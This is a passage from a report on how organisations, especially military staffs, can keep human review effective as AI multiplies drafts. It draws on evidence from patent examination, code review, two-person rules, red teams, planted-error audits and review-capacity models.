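| 13, with some signing authority | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| 14 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Experience cannot explain the whole rise. Examiners spend different numbers of years in each grade, which let Frakes and Wasserman separate the effect of experience from that of promotion. In the higher grades, an examiner's grant rate jumped on promotion and eventually drifted down. Pay is also an unlikely explanation, because examiners get raises within a grade, and their grant rates did not keep rising with those raises.

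Lighter supervision is harder to rule out because the last two promotions let examiners sign some or all of their own decisions. But grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, which bring no such right. Rejections for obviousness declined most, falling by 5 percentage points as a share of all rejections. These take the most time because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents.

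Examiners also seem to have searched less. On average they contributed 55% of the prior art listed in granted patents, and applicants supplied the rest. The examiners' share fell by 5 percentage points between grades 7 and 14, or by 2 points after allowing for experience. Some of the extra patents were probably weak. When inventors also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application, patents granted at grade 14 were 7 percentage points less likely to be approved in both places.

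The errors went in one direction because the law makes approval the default. An examiner who runs out of time without being able to state a reason to reject an application has to grant it. A headquarters can choose its own default. If it treats an unread plan for an air strike as rejected, a shortage of reviewers causes delay and lost opportunities instead of unchecked strikes. An unchecked plan to evacuate a flooded village, however, may be better than none.

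Frakes and Wasserman estimated that the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time per application as a grade 7 examiner. But the extra time would be expensive. In artificial intelligence, for example, a grade 14 examiner would need almost twice as long for each application. In a proposal for the Hamilton Project, a policy programme at the Brookings Institution, they recommended more examiner time, limits on repeat applications and changes to the fees, which currently give the office a financial reason to grant patents.

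This is unusually strong evidence about real reviewers doing their normal work. It doesn't give a detection rate, though, because nobody knows which of the million applications deserved a patent. The examiners lost half their time over several years, while the staff in the invented example at the start of this report lost nine-tenths of theirs in a day. The patent data don't show the effect of a cut that large.

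### Reading speed and AI-written code

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, measured the link between speed and errors more directly. They analysed two sets of programs, 371 and 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work. Reading speed affected the share of defects the developers removed, even after allowing for each developer's ability. At the recommended pace of 200 lines an hour or slower, they found more than half of the defects in code and nearly two-thirds of those in designs, so a large share still got through. A reviewer who did not write the program might have to read even more slowly.

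AI has since made that pace hard to keep. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. They reached the target in the tenth month. The number of proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% of changes to 84%.

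Because the total number of changes had tripled, people as a group were commenting on about 1.7 times as many as before, but the number that no person had reviewed grew about ninefold. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. If every change were of median size, reading one developer's monthly output at 200 lines an hour would have taken about 4 hours before the target and about 13 hours in April 2026.

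The company saw no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. Perhaps the lost reviews had been catching few problems, or the automated reviewers replaced them well. He and colleagues are more cautious, because these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company's own measure, completed changes per engineer, reflected the extra speed but not the loss of review.

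Public projects give a less alarming picture when AI-written and human-written changes are compared fairly. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of AI-written changes on the code-sharing site GitHub received no review. But in projects that had both kinds of change, 29% of AI-written changes and 35% of human-written ones went unreviewed. From their counts, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written changes and 31% of the human-written ones. However, about a quarter of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, compared with 2% on human-written changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports less human review in open-source AI projects as signs of automation increase, but the gap between AI-written and other changes disappears when each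 contributor counts equally. A few very productive accounts may therefore be responsible for much of the gap.

Software organizations disagree about whether people should review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) quotes one firm's instruction to its AI agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans", while the Debian project requires a human reviewer for every change. In the paper's survey of 2,590 developers at a large company, those who used AI to help them review found it no easier to keep up. The survey can't show whether AI fails to help or whether the most overloaded developers are more likely to use it.

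Reviewers are also spending their time differently. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight activities by the time they took. Running the code ranked about one place higher when AI had written it, and writing feedback ranked lower. That seems sensible, because running a program provides evidence that reading it doesn't. A staff can test only parts of a plan this way, for example by driving the route or telephoning the depot. It also can't undo a bad air strike the way a developer undoes a bad change, so a stable rate of reversals at a software company should give a headquarters little reassurance.

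### A second reader

The EU AI Act has a two-person rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The rule doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in those fields can do great harm. According to a recital, a log of the two verifications may be enough proof, but the log doesn't show whether the second person studied the photographs or only the first person's answer.

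Two-person rules also serve different purposes. The rule for handling American nuclear weapons is mainly meant to stop one person from doing something unauthorised, and it works if the second person is merely present and honest. A second person who is there to find mistakes also has to look for them.

Suppose one careful reader finds 60% of the errors in a plan. Two such readers who miss errors independently would find 84%. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and finds only 35%, together they would find 58%, slightly less than the single careful reader and with twice the staff. Some evidence supports this worry. Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000 that two-person crews in a simulated flight task were as likely as people working alone to follow the automation's wrong instructions and to miss events it failed to report.

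A second reader also needs to find more errors than the first would find if given the same extra time. On the invented curve from the start of this report, two independent readers who spend 90 minutes each find 86% of errors, the same share that one reader finds in three hours. Several readers with the same blind spot still miss the same error, as the radiotherapy figures showed, so a second reader is worth adding when they know something the first does not or start from different evidence.

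The American review of major war plans does well on this point because it sends each plan to many offices, and a logistics agency can spot problems that an intelligence agency can't. It also helps that senior officials discuss a plan's assumptions before its details. That order used to keep planners from spending months drafting from a false assumption. When AI does the drafting, it mainly saves time for reviewers, who don't have to read annexes built on an assumption that has already failed. A headquarters with a day instead of a year could keep the same order and spend the first hour on assumptions alone.

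Circulating a plan widely fails as a check when every office assumes another has checked a point. Before the Belgrade bombing, reviewers at several levels took the embassy's location as settled. A staff could prevent this by assigning a named office to check each key assumption, though this would add some paperwork. No published count seems to exist of the faults that joint reviewers find or miss, so the case for their procedure relies on reasoning.

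Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, propose something similar for scientists who work with AI. "Verification debt" is their term for checks that people postpone while building on the unchecked claims. Under their proposal, work stops at "decision gates" until someone has checked the claims that the next step depends on, or an accountable person has openly accepted the risk. Before the Minab strike, according to CNN's sources, commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was old. A gate would still have let them go ahead, but someone would have had to sign for the risk. Nobody has yet tested the proposal, and under pressure the signature could easily become a formality.

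### Teams that argue against the plan

An opposing team's job is to find reasons a plan will fail. Soldiers call it a red team when it plays the enemy or attacks the plan from outside. Business school researchers have studied a simpler version, the devil's advocate.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared three ways for groups to make a business decision. Some groups talked until they agreed. In others, half the group made a proposal and the other half criticised it. In the rest, the second half instead drew up a counterproposal from opposite assumptions. Judges rated the recommendations from both forms of conflict above those from consensus. Counterproposals were the best way to bring out assumptions worth questioning. But members of the consensus groups were happier with their group and accepted its decision more readily, which matters for staff who have to keep working together.

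The critic may also need to believe the objections. In an experiment by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001), a person who really disagreed stimulated better thinking than someone playing devil's advocate. A headquarters can't order an officer to disagree sincerely, but it can choose officers who already have doubts or bring in people from the unit that has to carry out the plan.

These were small groups discussing written cases, and the outcome was a rating rather than a real-world result. An opposing team is also useful only if someone has to respond to what it finds. In the American military exercise Millennium Challenge in 2002, a retired Marine general, Paul Van Riper, commanded the enemy side and sank 16 American ships in a surprise attack with missiles and small boats. The organisers restored the ships and restricted what his side could do, and he gave up command. They had a practical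 reason, since thousands of troops still had other things to rehearse.

A second team can also be wrong. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet strength. Most of the panel already believed the agency was too complacent, and later evidence showed that Team B had exaggerated several Soviet weapons programmes. A commander should therefore treat an objection as a question to check. If the opposing team doubts that a bridge is open, calling the engineers settles the question better than debating it.

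The time required depends on when the team starts. Four officers who spend three hours attacking one plan use 12 hours, half of the hypothetical staff's daily capacity. The staff can spare that time for the one course of action a commander intends to use, but not for all 80 drafts. When the drafts are alternatives for one operation, the team could attack the assumptions they share.

### Planted errors

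A headquarters can't learn from any of these arrangements how many errors its reviewers miss. Airports can test their screeners for this with threat image projection, a feature of many X-ray machines that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener presses a button to report the weapon, or misses it, the machine shows that it was a test. Managers learn what share of planted weapons each screener finds, and screeners who might never meet a real bomb get regular practice.

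Such a test checks only whether screeners spot the weapons in its library on an X-ray image. Undercover testers who carry forbidden items through the whole checkpoint can get very different results. In 2015 ABC News reported that American testers had got fake weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Similarly, a headquarters that planted only contradictory timings would not learn whether its reviewers notice a false fact.

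However, someone could plant a false fact in a draft, such as that a bridge is open when the engineers' log shows it closed. A reviewer would catch the error by calling the engineers, but not by reading only the draft. This would test whether reviewers confirm facts outside the draft, which is the most important check and the one they are most likely to skip when hurried. Naito recommends periodic audits with planted errors to detect whether review gets worse after an institution limits its reviewers' workload.

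Testing reviewers with planted errors takes little of their time. If two of the hypothetical staff's 80 daily drafts contained a planted error, reviewers would spend 2.5% of their time on tests. After ten weeks the staff would have 100 results, enough to estimate a 70% detection rate to within about 9 percentage points. Each of the four reviewers would have only 25 results, and the margin of about 18 points would be too wide to rank them fairly. Experts would also have to invent convincing errors, which may take longer than finding them.

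The main danger is that a planted error stays in the plan. Unlike an imaginary gun, which vanishes from the screen, a bridge falsely listed as open could send a convoy to a river it can't cross. One person therefore has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before anyone can issue an approved plan. Staff also have to know that tests are going on, or the first error they discover will look like sabotage. This method should transfer to plans better than most, because it tests a headquarters' own reviewers on its own plans. The radiotherapy studies have shown that it works on long technical plans.

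### When drafts multiply and reviewers do not

Recent models of review capacity come mostly from people worried about patents and scientific papers. Naito's is the simplest. Let *s* be the reviewers' capacity divided by their present load, and *g* the yearly growth of the load. If capacity stays the same, the load exceeds it after *t* years:

t = ln(s) / ln(1 + g)

Reviewers who are busy a quarter of the time (*s* = 4) will be overloaded in 5.3 years if their load grows by 30% a year. Doubling their number extends this to 7.9 years, while halving the growth rate extends it to 9.9. The advantage of halving the growth rate shrinks or disappears when reviewers start with less spare capacity. Those who are already busy half the time gain about the same from either remedy.

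Naito prefers to cap what enters review. An institution fixes the hours its reviewers may work, say 100 a week, and carries unfinished work over. This protects the depth of each check, but the queue can still grow, so the institution must also limit what each person may submit. If it limits only the number of submissions, people with AI will submit fewer and longer documents, so Naito adds a score based on things anyone can count, such as pages, claims and references. Submitters with a high score would have to wait in person at an office for two hours or more per submission before their work could enter the queue. Naito does not recommend this wait as it stands, and offers it mainly to show that a barrier can work without anyone judging content or taking payment.

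In Naito's simulation, the whole scheme postponed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone. This advantage disappeared in most runs if submitters learned to get around the score within about six years. When the review time per submission did not increase, limiting the number of submissions was enough to prevent overload for the full 30 years. The simulation's input ranges are assumptions, because no institution has tried the scheme.

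A headquarters doesn't need to keep out strangers, but it should expect its planners to evade a cap in the same way. If each planning section may submit five plans a week, the plans will probably get longer and include more options. A cap can also exclude the best plan, which is the strongest reason to have software, or a person skimming the drafts, choose among them first.

*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) explains how easier drafting could reduce the amount of reviewing as well as increase the demand for it. In its model, researchers know how good their work is, but a journal editor does not. An ambitious paper used to be a fair sign of quality, because writing one took weak researchers more effort than it was worth. AI removes much of that effort. The editor then has to demand even broader papers, which take longer to review, or stop trying to tell strong work from weak. Reviewers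 volunteer more time when they expect to establish more useful science, so they offer less as the average paper gets worse. Past a certain point, easier drafting no longer increases the amount of verified knowledge and may reduce it, even if the editor makes the best possible choices. If the editor could see quality directly, easier drafting would never reduce the amount of verified knowledge.

Achim cites figures from one submission system in which reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. Invitations more than doubled over that period, so reviewers accepted at least as many as before. That fits a growing burden better than a shrinking supply of reviewers. Staff officers can't refuse to review plans, but the harbourmasters and engineers they phone can stop answering if most of the calls are about plans that nobody will use.

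Reviewers can also spend more time on the drafts that could do the most harm. Suppose that 8 of the invented staff's 80 drafts could cause deaths and the other 72 could only waste fuel. If every draft gets 18 minutes, reviewers miss about 0.65 serious errors a day in the dangerous plans. If they give those eight plans two hours each and the rest about seven minutes, the figure falls to 0.21, while missed errors in the other plans rise from 5.9 a day to 6.7. That trade is worth making if the labels are right, but if two dangerous plans are labeled harmless, the figure rises to about 0.34. The label may come from the same records as the plan, and a school listed as a naval building would not have gone to the reviewers who handle schools. Reviewers should therefore examine a few randomly chosen plans from the supposedly harmless group in full.

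The last remedy is to make the drafter show that the plan is sound. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 61% of the reviewers surveyed called careless AI-written submissions from newcomers at least a minor problem, and 26% called them a major one. Newman and colleagues found that developers rated more checking by authors and their tools, before anyone else saw the code, among the most helpful changes. They recommend that authors first go through a round of AI review and correction. Achim's model supports charging a fee that rises with the scope of a submission. A headquarters could do much the same by giving each planning section a weekly allowance of reviewer hours, so a section that sends forty careless plans uses up its own allowance.

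In planning, proof would mean a list of the facts a draft depends on, with the source and date of each. Compiling it once takes less work than having every reviewer search for the same facts. But an AI can produce a convincing list as easily as a convincing plan, so a reviewer still has to check some of the entries. If those turn out to be false, the section should lose its right to quick review.

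### When waiting costs lives

Commanders and emergency managers have good reason to object that people may die while a plan waits for review. If a staff spends an hour reviewing a strike on a rocket launcher, the launcher may fire during that hour. The House committee that investigated Hurricane Katrina found that officials had 56 hours' warning in August 2005 but ordered everyone to leave New Orleans only 19 hours before landfall. Mayor Ray Nagin had reportedly asked city lawyers whether he could give such an order, partly because hotels and other businesses might sue. The committee concluded that the incomplete evacuation led to deaths.

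The reply is right about some checks and wrong about others, and rough arithmetic can help tell which. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of a serious error that would kill 40 people, so using it unchecked would kill four people on average. On the invented curve, the first hour of checking saves about two lives, the second saves one and the third saves half of one. If each hour of delay causes an average of one and a half deaths, the staff should check for one hour and then act. If it causes three, they should act at once. Nobody in a real emergency knows these numbers well, but a commander usually knows whether the danger is growing by the hour or the target will still be there next week.

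Part of a plan can often start while reviewers check the rest. Officials can call in bus drivers and open shelters before anyone has confirmed every route, since they can easily reverse those steps. Some delay also comes from waiting for review. In the hypothetical queue of 360 drafts, a plan may wait weeks for a three-hour check, so shortening the queue would save far more time than shortening the check.

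Some checks can also be done before the emergency. For example, lawyers could have determined before a storm formed whether a mayor may order people out of their homes, since that question doesn't change when a storm approaches.
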